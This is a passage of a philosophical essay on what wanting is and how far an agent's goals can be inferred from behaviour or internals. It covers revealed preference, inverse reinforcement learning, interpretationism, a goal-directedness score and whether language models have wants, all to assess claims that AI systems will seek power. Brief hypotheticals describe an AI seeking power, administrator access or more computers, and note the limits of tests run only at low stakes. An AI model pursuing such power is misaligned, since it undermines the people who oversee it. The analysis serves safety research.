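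But people who warn about power-seeking usually want to know what would happen if something changed, so they need to know about causes. Beck considers someone who chooses coffee over tea, and who also chooses a coin toss that might win her coffee over one that might win her tea. If we guided her hand to the tea, we wouldn't expect her to start choosing the coin toss for tea. The two choices go together because something in her produces both, and guiding her hand doesn't change whatever that is. If we instead changed how much she likes coffee, both choices would probably change.

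The difference can also affect predictions. Suppose we observe Thoma's coffee drinker only on days without important meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea then describes every choice we've seen, but it is false as a claim about what goes on inside her, because the mechanism that makes her choose coffee also responds to meetings. Beck holds that a preference is a state that causes choices, and that ascribing one narrows down the mechanisms that could have produced them, even if we don't know the details. A safety team that has tested an agent only when nothing important was at stake is in the same position as the observer of the coffee drinker.

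### A utility function for any behaviour

People sometimes argue that advanced agents will maximise a utility function, and that maximisers seek power. But everything maximises some utility function if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like.

Suppose a café sells tea, coffee and cocoa, and may offer any two of them or all three. That makes three menus with two drinks and one with three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways for a customer to choose one drink from each menu. Only 6 of these fit a strict ranking of the drinks, one for each possible ranking. Saying that she has a stable ranking therefore rules out the other 18, such as ordering tea when the choice is tea or coffee, but coffee when cocoa is also available.

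If a drink counts as a different option on each menu, then tea from the menu with only tea and coffee is one option and tea from the full menu is another. No option then appears on more than one menu, so no two choices can conflict, and all 24 patterns fit some ranking of the options. The shopper who bought whichever was more expensive also becomes consistent if biscuits in a week when they are expensive count as one good and biscuits in a week when they are cheap count as another.

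For any agent, we can define a utility function that the agent maximises whatever it does. A *history* is everything that has happened up to some point. The function assigns 1 to a complete history if the agent does in it exactly what it would in fact do at each step, and 0 to every other history. A robot that twitches at random maximises the utility of having twitched in just that way, and a rock maximises the utility of lying still. Maximising such a function doesn't imply seeking power, because a robot that parks in a corner until its battery dies also gets the highest possible score.

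So we need some limit on how outcomes may be described, and there are several candidates:

- *Fix the descriptions before looking at the choices.* If the goods are packets of tea and packets of biscuits, whatever their price, then the shopper can be inconsistent.
- *Let utility depend only on certain results*, such as how many parcels arrive by evening. Then a robot that could deliver ten parcels and delivers none isn't maximising.
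- *Require the same function to predict new choices.* A function that we have to rewrite after every surprise predicts nothing.
- *Distinguish two outcomes only if the agent cares about the difference.* Beck describes a proposal of this kind by the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli. It brings back motives, so a strict behaviourist can't use it.

Each of these restrictions gives the claim some content, so it could be false. Someone who says that a system maximises utility and will therefore seek power needs a restriction under which both parts are true of that system. The axioms of consistent choice don't supply one, because an agent can satisfy them while always preferring poverty to wealth.

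### Inferring rewards from what an agent does

Machine-learning researchers faced the same problems when they tried to get computers to infer people's goals. A *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or action, and a *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the computer looks for a policy that collects a lot of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in a 2000 paper, the computer observes the policy and tries to find the reward function.

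Many reward functions always fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every action makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything an agent does. Ng and Russell proposed preferring reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rule excludes the zero function, but it is a way of choosing among reward functions that all fit the behaviour.

In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divided the ambiguity into two parts. One is harmless, because doubling all the rewards, or adding 5 to each of them, doesn't change which behaviour is best. The other comes from seeing the agent in too few environments. If the charger stands next to the parcel depot, a robot that drives there could be after either, and an experimenter can find out which by moving them apart. Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can rearrange the environment in every relevant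 way can, in principle, identify the reward function, leaving only the harmless ambiguity.

This success depends on strong assumptions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list four: the agent sees everything relevant, it maximises utility perfectly, it carries its goal over perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They also note that an agent may have the goal but fail because it lacks the capability.

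*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on what an observer can infer when the agent's picture of the world is wrong. As Arghal and colleagues summarise the result, gaps between the agent's internal model and its actual environment, and shifts to unfamiliar situations, strictly limit what we can infer about its goals. One of the proofs constructs a model that matches all the observed interactions but sets an outcome to 0 or 1 in cases outside them. More observations of the same kind won't solve this form of the umbrella problem.

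### When the agent may be irrational

Most of these methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. People often aren't, so many researchers assume instead that they are *noisily* rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but sometimes slip. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Take someone who wants to finish a thesis but doesn't open the file for thirty days. Under this model, she would open it on about 73% of days if opening it were worth 1 more to her than leaving it closed, and on about 27% of days if it were worth 1 less. After thirty closed days, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by a factor of e³⁰, or about ten trillion, so a researcher using this method would interpret her procrastination as a preference for not writing.

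*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that we can't infer both what an agent wants and how rational it is from its behaviour alone. The paper splits an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which is whatever turns rewards into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both *R* and *p* from it.

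Three ways of splitting the policy always work. Here is what they look like for a robot that has a low battery and can either charge or park:

| Planner | Reward for charging | Reward for parking | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Charges |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Charges |
| Indifferent: ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Charges |

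The rational robot wants to charge. The anti-rational robot wants not to and is perfectly bad at getting its way, and the indifferent robot wants nothing. We can do the same for any policy, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. (This is the trick that made the rock a maximiser.)

Moving the charger doesn't help this time, because every planner *p* has a reversed planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Given −*R*, the reversed planner does what *p* does with *R* in every environment, since the two minus signs cancel. Amin and Singh's experiments work because they assume that the agent is rational.

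Preferring simpler hypotheses gives us little reason to reject the anti-rational robot. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By that measure, the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because it needs only two extra minus signs. The three splits in the table are also close to the simplest possible. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce the policy by running the planner on the reward function, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three splits.

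They also argue that the split a sensible person would accept is *more* complex than these, since it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include facts like that. They support this conjecture with examples rather than a proof, but the result about the minus signs doesn't depend on it.

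Which split is right matters even if they all predict the same behaviour, although a strict revealed-preference theorist would say that there is nothing to be right about. If an engineer repairs the planner and leaves the reward function alone, the rational robot goes on charging, but the anti-rational one stops because it now acts to increase its reward instead of reducing it. Likewise, the prediction that an AI system will pursue its present goals more effectively as it becomes more capable assumes that we have already separated the goals from the capability. The split also matters to anyone who wants to help, since a helper who gets the sign of a person's preferences wrong will work to bring about what that person least wants.

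Information from outside the behaviour could settle the question. For the robot, an engineer could check whether the program picks the action with the highest score or the lowest. We can't check other people this way, yet we constantly judge what they want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

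## The view that a want is a role in a larger pattern of belief and action

Philosophers learned well before machine-learning researchers did that wants and beliefs are hard to tell apart from behaviour. Many philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century were behaviourists. The simplest version of behaviourism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes it, holds that believing it is raining is just being disposed to behave in certain observable ways. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each pointed out a problem with this. Expecting rain disposes someone to take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and wanting to stay dry does so only if she expects rain. A behaviourist therefore can't define either state without mentioning the other.

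Stalnaker's definition of desire has the same gap, because it mentions the agent's beliefs without saying what a belief is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes his companion definition of belief, which in turn relies on desire. On this definition, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires, whatever they are, if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

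### Two unknowns, solved together

Circles like this are harmless in algebra. If we know only that x + y = 10, we can't find x without y or y without x. If we also know that x − y = 4, then x is 7 and y is 3, even though both equations contain both unknowns.

In papers from 1970 and 1972, the philosopher David Lewis used a device of Frank Ramsey's to do the same for the words in a theory. He compared it to a detective who announces that X, Y and Z committed a murder together and then tells us what each of them did. We find out who X is by looking for three people who fit the whole story. To define mental words, we write down what we ordinarily assume about beliefs and desires, replace the words with variables, and look for states that fit. Here is a very small theory of a delivery robot:

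- Seeing the station straight ahead tends to make the robot believe that driving forward will get it charged.
- A low battery tends to make it want to be charged.
- The belief and the desire together tend to make it drive forward, other things being equal, and neither does so alone.

The *Ramsey sentence* of this theory is "There are two states, x and y, such that seeing the station ahead tends to cause x, a low battery tends to cause y, and x and y together, but neither alone, tend to cause driving forward, other things being equal." This sentence contains no mental words. If exactly one pair of states fits it, wanting to be charged is being in state y.

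The sentence can also be false. A robot on a fixed route drives to the station every day, but its battery level doesn't affect where it goes, so no state of the robot fits y, and the robot doesn't want to be charged.

We need the clauses about what *causes* the two states because the clause about driving forward is not enough to determine both the belief and the want. An observer who sees the robot drive to an empty spot has the same problem. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar distinction between theories on which a state's content depends on the information it carries and theories on which it depends on how the system uses the state. He notes that theories based on use often leave many questions about content open, and that philosophers increasingly appeal to both information and use.

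Lewis's method makes a version of "whoever wants an end seeks the means" true by definition, because a state with no tendency to combine with beliefs and produce action wouldn't count as a desire. But it applies only when other things are equal, and often they aren't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is thirsty, knows how to get a drink, and stays on the couch, probably because he wants something else more. To predict whether he will get up, we need to know beforehand how strong his desires are.

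Lewis also allowed for exceptions. Some of our ordinary assumptions about the mind may be wrong, so he thought a state could qualify by fitting most of them. In a 1980 paper he imagined a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers. Lewis held that the man is in pain because he is in the state that plays the usual role of pain in other people. Suppose that one robot out of a thousand has a cut wire between state y and its wheels. On this view, the robot still wants to be charged, even though it does nothing to get charged. By definition, this want *typically* leads robots of that kind to charge, but we have to examine the particular robot to know whether it will. The definition is less helpful for a system that is the first of its kind, since we can't yet say what is typical.

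### Getting to know Karl

For a functionalist like Lewis, the robot has beliefs and desires only if states inside it play the right roles. Interpretationists start with the whole agent and say it has whatever beliefs and desires the best interpretation assigns to it. The two views can conflict over a machine Ned Block imagined, which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say. Someone who interprets only its behaviour may have to credit it with beliefs and desires, but a functionalist can answer that nothing inside it plays either role.

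Donald Davidson named the project "radical interpretation" in 1973. His interpreter has to work out what a stranger believes, wants and means, all together, from behaviour alone. Lewis replied in 1974 with a version about a man called Karl. As Chalmers explains, Lewis gives the interpreter every physical fact about Karl, including those about his brain, and asks her to "solve for the rest".

She can't do it from the facts alone, so Lewis added principles about what people are like. Karl's beliefs should roughly fit his evidence, his desires should make sense given the life he has led, and his actions should be reasonable in light of both. These principles exclude the rock that wants to make people happy, because a rock has no senses and so no evidence about slingshots. They also exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational robot. An interpretationist can agree that behaviour alone doesn't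 rule the robot out, but say that being roughly reasonable is part of what it is to have wants.

Daniel Dennett put the view in terms of prediction. We could try to predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its design, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and will find a good move. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. In a passage that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, he held that anything whose behaviour we can predict well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

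The obvious worry is that this makes having a mind too easy. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. One reply is that the intentional stance is justified only when it predicts behavior that a simpler rule can't. "It switches the heating on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything the thermostat does, but no such rule predicts what a good chess program does. Another reply is to accept that the thermostat has wants. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationism lets very simple creatures have beliefs and desires, and doesn't assume that these require consciousness or intelligence. On that version, learning that a machine wants something tells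 us less about it than we might have thought.

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, describes an Ideal Interpreter whose judgements about a person's beliefs and desires must match the truth. Real interpreters can be wrong, even if wants depend on interpretation, because they have seen only some of what the agent does. For example, if a robot carries parcels in one yard but would abandon them in any other, then "it wants to deliver parcels" is probably wrong, even if nobody ever takes it to another yard.

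A harder problem is that two interpretations might fit an agent equally well. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the numbers differ and the facts are the same. Dennett also accepted that two interpretations could be tied, with no further fact to decide between them. Such a tie is less worrying if both interpretations predict the same actions in every situation, since they then make the same prediction about whether the agent would seize power. Most of the rival interpretations that people worry about predict different actions in some situation. For example, software that wants money for its own sake would accept money it could never spend, while software that wants only what money buys wouldn't bother. An observer who has never made that offer may mistakenly think the two interpretations are tied.

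An interpreter can also sometimes explain why an agent passed up a means to what it wants. If a program that seems to want higher sales turns down access to a customer database, she may suppose that it saw no use for the data. But if it refuses fifty times, and its instructions list the uses, she would do better to change her mind about what it wants. Interpretationism thus guarantees that agents take many of the means they believe in, but not that they take any particular one, such as acquiring power.

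### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Roughly, MEG is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by supposing that it acts at random.

We start with a utility function that represents the goal. For each level of success that is possible, we construct an imaginary agent that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as it can be. (This is what "maximum entropy" refers to.) These imaginary agents range from perfectly competent to perfectly incompetent. We then pick the one that best predicts the real agent:

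MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the real agent's policy, π′ is the policy of an imaginary agent, and π′(d | s) is the probability that the imaginary agent takes action d in situation s. There are n actions to choose from, so a random guess would give each one probability 1/n. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what the real agent does.

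Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end, and the mouse can tell which. It goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The imaginary agent that best predicts the mouse also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing would average ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

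The same formula gives very different results for different utility functions:

| Mouse | Score if utility is getting the cheese | Score if utility is ending up on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Goes away from the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

Someone who tested only for cheese would conclude that the mouse in the last row has no goal. The mouse that mostly avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that mostly finds it, because it is equally predictable. Likewise, a robot that could deliver a parcel but always parks instead gets the maximum score for delivering parcels. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could fix this by making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

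If we don't know the goal, we can compute the score for each utility function in a class and take the highest. But the class can't be so broad that it includes functions of the agent's own actions, because then every agent that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score, as the rock did when its utility was lying still. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. They describe MEG as measuring the *evidence* for goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides.

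In one of their experiments, which used a small grid with a cliff along one edge, they made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to as many as four in each of two directions. The score of an agent that played perfectly went down. When many ways of behaving lead to a result, achieving it is weaker evidence of having aimed at it. The same should hold for power: if almost anything a system does would gain it access, the fact that it gained access is very little evidence that it sought power.

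They also proved a theorem which implies that MEG can't show that an agent wants something merely as a means when the agent's choices can affect its end only through that means. Suppose a robot decides each night whether to charge, and this decision affects the next day's deliveries only through the battery. Then the robot scores at least as high for some goal concerning its battery as for any goal concerning deliveries. If the means is power, we can't tell from a high score whether the agent wants power for its own sake.

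MEG is an early measure, and MacDermott and colleagues tested it only in that small grid. Computing it requires running many policies in the agent's environment, which may be impractical for large systems, and the score can change when the agent meets new situations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese, wandering is as good a way of pursuing it as any, and every mouse scores 0. The Cubs fan who can't affect the World Series would also score 0, however much he wants his team to win. They also ask how finely we should describe a goal, such as whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. An interpretationist could accept most of this, since she thinks that to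 have a goal is to fit a good model, but she then has to say which models are good.

In later work, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed a measure in 2025 that accounts for what an agent is able to do, and Arghal and colleagues combine behavioural tests with attempts to decode an agent's plans from its internal activity.

### What a language model might want

Developers build agents out of language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, by adding memory and tools. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a simulated town of such agents, in which one agent's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then did many things that would tend to bring about a successful party, given what it had observed. If a want is a role, the sentence about the party in the agent's memory counts as a want only if it affects what the agent notices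 and does, as it apparently did here.

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal states that represent the world. They are undecided about whether the models also have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of desire requires. They point out that agents that write software break a task into parts, test their work and try something else when a plan fails, and that it is natural to describe this behavior in terms of wants. But the user sets the goal, and sessions often begin with no memory of earlier ones.

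That the goal comes from a user doesn't seem a good reason to deny that the agent has it. People come to want things because someone asked them to, and the interpretationist looks at what an agent does with a goal, wherever it came from. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as a more serious problem. A small change in how someone words a request can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see its actions as many means to one end. They offer two replies:

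- Each conversation creates a separate agent. The one that is playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem that another one wrote yesterday.
- The model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and what it says varies because it doesn't always say what it believes.

Defenders of the reply about pleasing the user need to predict successfully which users will get which answers. If they can explain every surprising answer as a lie, they are treating the model as others treated the rock. The reply about separate agents matters for power-seeking because, if a want lasts only as long as a conversation, power that outlasts the conversation does not help satisfy it, unless the want concerns something later. Access to more computers during a long task could still be useful.

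Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties the agent to the conversation. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that desire, whether or not it really has one. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) places the character's mind in the exchange between user and model, so one character could continue even if several models took turns writing its replies.

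In 2025 Goldstein and Harvey Lederman asked what an interpretationist should say ChatGPT wants. A desire to help the user explains much more of what the chatbot writes than a desire to predict the next word correctly. The first stage of training rewards correct prediction, but an interpretationist cares about what the chatbot does now. It mostly continues text that it is writing itself, so if it wanted its predictions to come true, it could repeat one word forever. The desire to help doesn't explain why the chatbot refuses some requests, so the interpreter has to add another desire, perhaps to avoid harm, and check whether the two together predict its behavior in new cases.

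Some philosophers would reject this approach. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. An interpretationist will answer that a system has intentions if intentions explain its behavior well. More observations of chatbots are unlikely to settle this, because the two sides disagree about what an intention is.

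### Looking for wants inside the system

We know far more about the inside of a language model than anyone has known about a person's brain, so Chalmers thinks something like Lewis's task with Karl could become practical. He proposes *thought logging*, a running record of a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. A fuller log would also record the system's reasons for each attitude. We could then see whether a system wanted power for its own sake or as a means to something else, which we can't always learn from MEG.

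A thought log has to record whole attitudes. If we know only that a system is representing "kill" and "humans", we can't tell whether the thought is to kill humans or not to kill them. Similarly, a system that represents a war may believe that one has started or have the goal of starting one. Existing methods mostly deal with belief. For example, researchers have located the activity that leads a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and altered the model so that it recommends flying to Rome to see the tower. Chalmers says that this method doesn't yet apply to goals, although it might be extended to them, and that no broad and reliable technique for thought logging exists.

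Researchers who look inside a system still have to say what a want is. Suppose they find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a conversation turns to administrator access. The system might want access, expect to get it, or merely represent the topic. To find out, they could strengthen the pattern and see whether the system starts trying to get access, but then they are identifying the want by the behaviour it produces. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* states the general claim in its title. The pattern is still useful, because once researchers have identified it in some situations, they can look for it in others before the system has done anything. If it appears and the system makes no attempt to get access, they have reason to think that they misidentified it.

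## The view that wanting explains pursuit and can exist without it

Some philosophers think that wanting and pursuing are different things, and that wanting usually causes pursuit. On this view, a system could want administrator access and do nothing to get it, or work hard to get it without wanting anything. By contrast, if every want has to be acted on, a system that never tries to get access doesn't want it.

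### Creatures that cannot act

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to their planet. They have thoughts and feelings and care a great deal about the weather, but their bodies can't do anything, and they aren't even disposed to behave in any way. If such creatures could want the sun to come out, then wanting isn't a disposition to act.

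Strawson thought that wanting is tied more closely to pleasure than to action. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simple version of his view, to want something to be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. A Watcher who is delighted when the clouds part and gloomy when they return therefore wants sun. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the Watchers refute the account of wanting as a disposition to act, but objects that Strawson hardly argues for his further claim that wanting or liking is all that is essential to desire.

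Smithies gives more of an argument in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, after changing the definition. Charlotte wants to watch an obscure sport again, but only because she doesn't know whether she will ever get the chance. She loses interest as soon as she learns that she will or that she won't, so she is never pleased to learn that she'll get what she wants. Smithies concludes that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one *imagines* it, or displeasure when one imagines its absence.

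One of Smithies's arguments is about how we know our own wants. You can find out whether you want another glass of wine by imagining having one and noticing how you feel about it, but to find out whether your guest wants one, you have to ask or watch. If wanting were a disposition to act, Smithies argues, you would have to work out your own wants in much the same way as your guest's. His opponents can reply that you do infer your own wants, from inner evidence that your guest can't see. But knowing what you want doesn't feel like inference, and Smithies thinks it usually isn't.

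He also adapts Lewis's madman. Suppose a flame hurts the madman just as it would hurt us, but the pain moves him to keep his hand in it. According to the dispositional account, the madman wants the pain to continue. It seems more natural to say that he wants it to stop and that something is wrong with how his wants lead to action. He is like Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational robot, except that he has feelings, which give us a reason to say that he wants the pain to stop rather than continue.

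Smithies accepts that we can also pursue means we don't want. Bob wants beer, his car is broken, and the only way to get beer is a long walk in the hot sun. If the thought of the walk gives Bob no pleasure, even as progress toward beer, Smithies thinks he will walk without wanting to. Finlay, by contrast, makes motivation toward the means part of wanting the end.

The main difficulty for this view is that people enjoy imagining things they don't seem to want. A man may enjoy the fantasy of leaving his family to live alone in the woods. Smithies replies that the man does want this a little, but wants other things much more. That may be true, but it's hard to see what evidence would show it was false.

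Pleasure theorists also disagree about whether the pleasure has to be conscious. Smithies ties desire to conscious feeling, so a robot without conscious feelings would want nothing, however hard it worked. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, thinks pleasure can be unconscious, as when the brain responds to signals from the gut about sugar. He holds that pleasure represents how good something is for the organism's survival and reproduction, and that a desire is a representation of an outcome with pleasure built into it. A machine might have something like this representation without being conscious.

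### Whether the Watchers would act if they could

One way to defend the dispositional account is to deny that the Watchers want anything. According to Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), the philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker take this view. They hold that a person wants something only if there is at least one kind of action that she doesn't think would be useless for getting it, and that the want ends when she believes she has it, since there is nothing left to do. Atheist Ethicist compares this to breaking a compass, replacing it a few minutes later, and concluding that there was no magnetic field in between.

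The other defence is that the Watchers *would* act if they could. Milligan accepts that a paralysed person can still be disposed to act, so the lack of a working body isn't enough to refute this defence. But he adopts Strawson's rule that the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. If Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of an opera, that doesn't mean a pile of the same chemicals is too, even though it would applaud if someone first arranged it into Milligan.

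We can see why the rule matters by imagining that a surgeon gives a Watcher an arm and a lever that clears the clouds. Whether she pulls the lever depends on how the surgeon connects the arm. If he wires her like the madman, she won't pull the lever when she longs for sun. So there is no single answer to what she would do if she could act. The defender might specify that the arm must be connected in the normal way, but a connection seems to count as normal because it lets creatures do what they want.

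Milligan's second rule is that the triggering conditions can't include changes in the agent's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or which acts would bring a desired outcome about. If changes in beliefs about desirability were allowed, we could say that Gandhi had a disposition to commit mass murder, because he would have tried to if he had come to believe that it was desirable. Almost everybody would have this disposition, but a disposition is supposed to tell us what someone is like now.

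The second part is less convincing. Suppose a thirsty hiker doesn't know there is a spring behind a rock, and walks straight to it when someone tells her. Milligan would say that until then she had only a disposition to *acquire* a disposition to go there. But the dispositional account already takes the agent's beliefs into account, and telling her about the spring is a good way to find out whether she wants water. If we couldn't count what an agent does after learning something new, it would be hard to test whether a robot wants to be charged.

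The claim that agents with ends seek power has the same problem. Someone can defend it against any counterexample by saying that the agent would have sought power if it had been able to, had known that power would help, and had wanted nothing else more. If we can keep adding conditions, the claim is true of every agent with an end, including one that will never take anything. It can be false only if we list the conditions before we observe the agent. For the delivery robot, these might be a low battery, working wheels and a correct map.

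### Explaining action by something other than action

Carolyn Morillo argued in 1990 that desires must be distinct from action because they explain it in a non-trivial way. If wanting tea were just being disposed to make tea, then "she made tea because she wanted some" would be nearly as trivial as saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

This argument is weaker than it looks, since we can identify a cause by its effects and still learn something. For example, "He died because he drank poison" rules out a heart attack. But Morillo is right that we learn more when we can describe the cause in other terms.

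She looked for those terms in neuroscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine by the brain's reward system, and that these releases, together with beliefs, start actions. We expect desires to play that role, so she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure.

Later evidence counts against her first step. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting on the reward system, and rats without a working reward system still seem to enjoy tastes. Smithies describes experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge that changed the amount of dopamine in rats' brains:

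- *More dopamine:* the rats ran faster toward sugary food but licked their lips no more often when they ate it. They would even work for food that seemed to disgust them.
- *Less dopamine:* the rats showed so little interest in food that they could starve unless someone fed them, but they still showed the usual signs of enjoying sugar.

Berridge describes this as "wanting" without "liking". Smithies thinks the rats with extra dopamine probably don't want the disgusting food, since they probably take no pleasure in the prospect of eating it. A defender of the dispositional view would say that they do. The experiments show that a real animal can pursue something without enjoying it, but they can't settle which side is using the word "want" correctly.

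### Wants as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder agrees with Morillo that the reward system is the common cause of action and pleasure, but he thinks that what it produces is learning. On his theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning.

Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, explains how this works. The reward system keeps comparing the reward it receives with the reward it expected:

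learning signal = reward received − reward expected

Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If his reward system predicted a reward of 2 and the smile is worth 5, the signal is +3, and he becomes more likely to step back next time. If the smile is worth only 1, the signal is −1, and he becomes less likely to do so. Schroeder and his co-author Nomy Arpaly would say that Juan wants the smile, or something it stands for such as her approval, because his brain treats it as a reward.

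The best argument for this theory is that scientists often discover what a familiar thing is. People could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemistry, and similarly we may recognise wants by their effects on action and feeling without knowing what they are. If a single system in the brain produces those effects, it is reasonable to identify wants with states of that system. The theory also explains why Quinn's man with the radios needn't want them on, since being disposed to turn them on isn't enough for wanting them on.

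But the theory has odd consequences. A creature could want sunny days without ever acting to bring them about or feeling better when they came. A review of Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he also has to say a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means to keeping things like blood sugar at the right level.

Pober thinks Schroeder chose the wrong part of the system. Homer loved a candy bar as a child, and his mouth waters when he unwraps one decades later, but he finds it far too sweet. Since he gets no reward from it, Schroeder's theory implies that he didn't want that candy bar, although he might have wanted the taste he remembered. Pober would rather say that Homer wanted the candy bar and was disappointed, so he identifies wants with states of the part of the system that *predicts* reward.

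He supports this with an experiment that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues published in 1992, in which monkeys could get juice by pressing the correct lever when a light blinked. At first their dopamine cells responded when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light instead. To help us get something, a want or a prediction has to come before we get it.

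Engineers often train a program with rewards and then switch off the learning before anyone uses it. Once nothing in a delivery robot produces a learning signal, both theories imply that it no longer wants to deliver parcels, even though it delivers them as well as before. That should do little to reassure anyone worried about what the robot will do next.

### Wants as appearances of goodness

Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie independently proposed that to want something is for it to *appear* good, which is different from believing that it is good. A cigarette can look good to a smoker who believes it is bad for her, just as two lines in an optical illusion can look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. According to a review of Oddie's 2005 book *Value, Reality and Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he allows that a person's wants can differ from her beliefs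 about what is good, but not from her experiences of what is good.

This theory is strongest in explaining how a want can make sense of an action from the agent's point of view. The man with the radios sees nothing good about having them on, which may be why it's strange to say that he wants them on. The *Introduction* to *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) reports that Döring and Eker disagree, arguing that the man would be just as puzzling if having the radios on did seem good to him. They also think that someone can want to go to the kitchen for a drink without representing this as good. Another contributor to the book describes a depressed Othello, who sees Desdemona's well-being as good but can't bring himself to want it.

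Rats are a problem too, since they seem to want to escape cats without having any idea of goodness. Smithies suggests that feeling pleasure in an outcome is already a primitive way of representing it as good. This is harder to apply to the robot whose stored score rises with every parcel delivered. The score might make deliveries appear good to the robot, or it might just count them. If we say the score represents goodness because the robot uses it to choose actions, we are again identifying the want by what it makes the robot do.

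### A mixture of dispositions, or a physical structure

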